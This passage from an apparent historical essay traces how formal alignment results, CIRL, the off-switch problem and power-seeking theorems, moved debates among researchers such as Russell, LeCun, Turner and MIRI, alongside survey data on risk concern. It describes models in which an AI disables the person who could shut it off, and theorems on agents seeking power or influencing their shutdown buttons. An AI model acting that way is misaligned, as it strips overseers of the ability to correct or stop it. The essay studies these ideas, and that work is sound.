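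The clearest example of the field adopting these results is the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Earlier editions treated AI as the design of systems that maximize an objective supplied by people. The fourth no longer assumes that the machine knows the objective, and it teaches both assistance games and the off-switch problem. Students therefore learn the formal results as ordinary course material, even if they have never visited an alignment forum.

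Russell co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers, however, so his textbook can't show that they persuaded him. Its third edition, from 2009, mentioned Omohundro's chess program and Yudkowsky's writing on friendly AI years before the theorems. Informal arguments had already convinced Russell that there was a problem, and the later papers gave him a solution to teach. He presented the same solution to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

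Russell used a formal model in a public argument that year with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a determined sceptic. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that machines need not have the survival instinct that evolution gave animals. Russell answered on Facebook with a small MDP, much like the chess robot's, in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee can disable the person who might switch it off. The robot loses no reward by disabling the person, so that is its optimal policy however small the chance of being switched off, even though it has no instincts or emotions.

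LeCun didn't dispute the calculation. He replied that only an incompetent designer would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, and that people could add more safeguards as problems appeared, much as they pass laws. The model had moved the argument from whether a machine needs an instinct to resist shutdown to whether designers would foresee and prevent the problem. This was progress in the debate, and it took only a few lines of text on social media, without a theorem or peer review. But it didn't make LeCun more worried, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below 1%, according to Field.

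The same disagreement shaped the power-seeking paper. Its abstract contrasts researchers who expect agents to seek power with others who point out that agents need not have human-like instincts. Thorstad writes that theorists began to offer theorems about power-seeking because the informal arguments had "proved unpersuasive". This may be true of the wider literature, but Turner's work began as an attempt to explain attainable utility preservation.

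### Other reasons to change one's mind

The obvious alternative explanation for changes in researchers' views is that AI improved. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Two widely publicized open letters about AI risk followed within months.

The most famous converts said they changed their minds because machines smarter than people seemed closer than they had expected. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider how soon they might arrive. He had taken part in the 2019 exchange between Russell and LeCun, so he knew the argument for years before he began to warn the public, but it apparently became urgent to him only when the technology seemed close.

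The surveys don't fit this explanation neatly either. Concern about Russell's problem rose most between 2016 and 2022, when the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023 that date moved 13 years closer, to 2047, but concern hardly changed. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

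ChatGPT can't explain the earlier rise, because it was released almost four months after the 2022 survey closed in August. The formal papers may have contributed, but so may Bostrom's and Russell's books, *Concrete Problems*, and everyday experience with systems that exploited their rewards or treated people unfairly. The published results don't record which of these, if any, respondents had in mind.

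Opinion may have moved further since then. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon".

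Public warnings have also continued. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has worked on alignment for many years, so his warning is not an example of a researcher from outside the field being persuaded. He describes a change in how soon he thinks it could happen, which theorems about optimal policies don't predict.

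### What it cost to win academic respect

University researchers had to decide how much of their motivation to put in a paper. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that some of the motivation for CIRL would not have passed peer review in 2015. He was talking about the limits on communicating goals to machines, which he traced to people's biology, training and upbringing. The remark could easily be misread as an admission that he had hidden a worry about extinction.

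He did connect this to existential risk. He expected that people would have to communicate their goals to advanced systems, because having machines imitate people would not be enough. The 2016 paper doesn't give this reason for studying the game. Leaving it out probably helped the paper reach a machine learning audience, and it also let that audience accept the mathematics without considering the worry that motivated it.

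The opposite risk with the power-seeking paper was that readers would think it proved more than it did. In 2021, before NeurIPS accepted it, a forum critic who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper warned against using it for outreach or citing it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. The critic counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and found no simple description of the environments the main claim covered. An early version included the claim that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but later versions presented this only as a conjecture. By then, the critic thought, a prominent sceptic of AI risk had already come to believe that the paper formalized instrumental convergence.

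The critic's best example was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. A player who dies at once is certain to end in one particular state, but a player who survives can't be sure of reaching any particular final state, because the ghost's position is part of the state. No relabelling of states turns a certain ending into an uncertain one, so the game lacks the exact symmetry the theorem needs. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that most goals favour survival, though that still seems likely.

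Turner replied that the advice would have been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He had since added more caveats than he had seen in most papers, including a plain statement that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. He also thought the conditions held in most of the environments he cared about. Turner had a point about the text, but later papers did overstate what the theorems prove, as the critic had expected. Turner himself came to call the theorems practically irrelevant to alignment.

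MIRI had doubts about trying to win over academics. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It worried that some findings might speed up dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to work on the problems instead of explaining them to outsiders. Yudkowsky was harsher in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where he accused most people in AI safety of choosing problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. When MIRI returned to persuasion in 2024, it prioritized policymakers and the public.

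Yudkowsky's criticism fits some of the history. Research on safe interruptibility kept only the part of corrigibility that yielded a theorem about standard algorithms. But referees also accepted papers with discouraging main results, such as Thornley's paper proving that useful agents will often try to influence whether their shutdown buttons are pressed. Referees seem to have favoured problems that researchers could state precisely, whether or not the results were encouraging.
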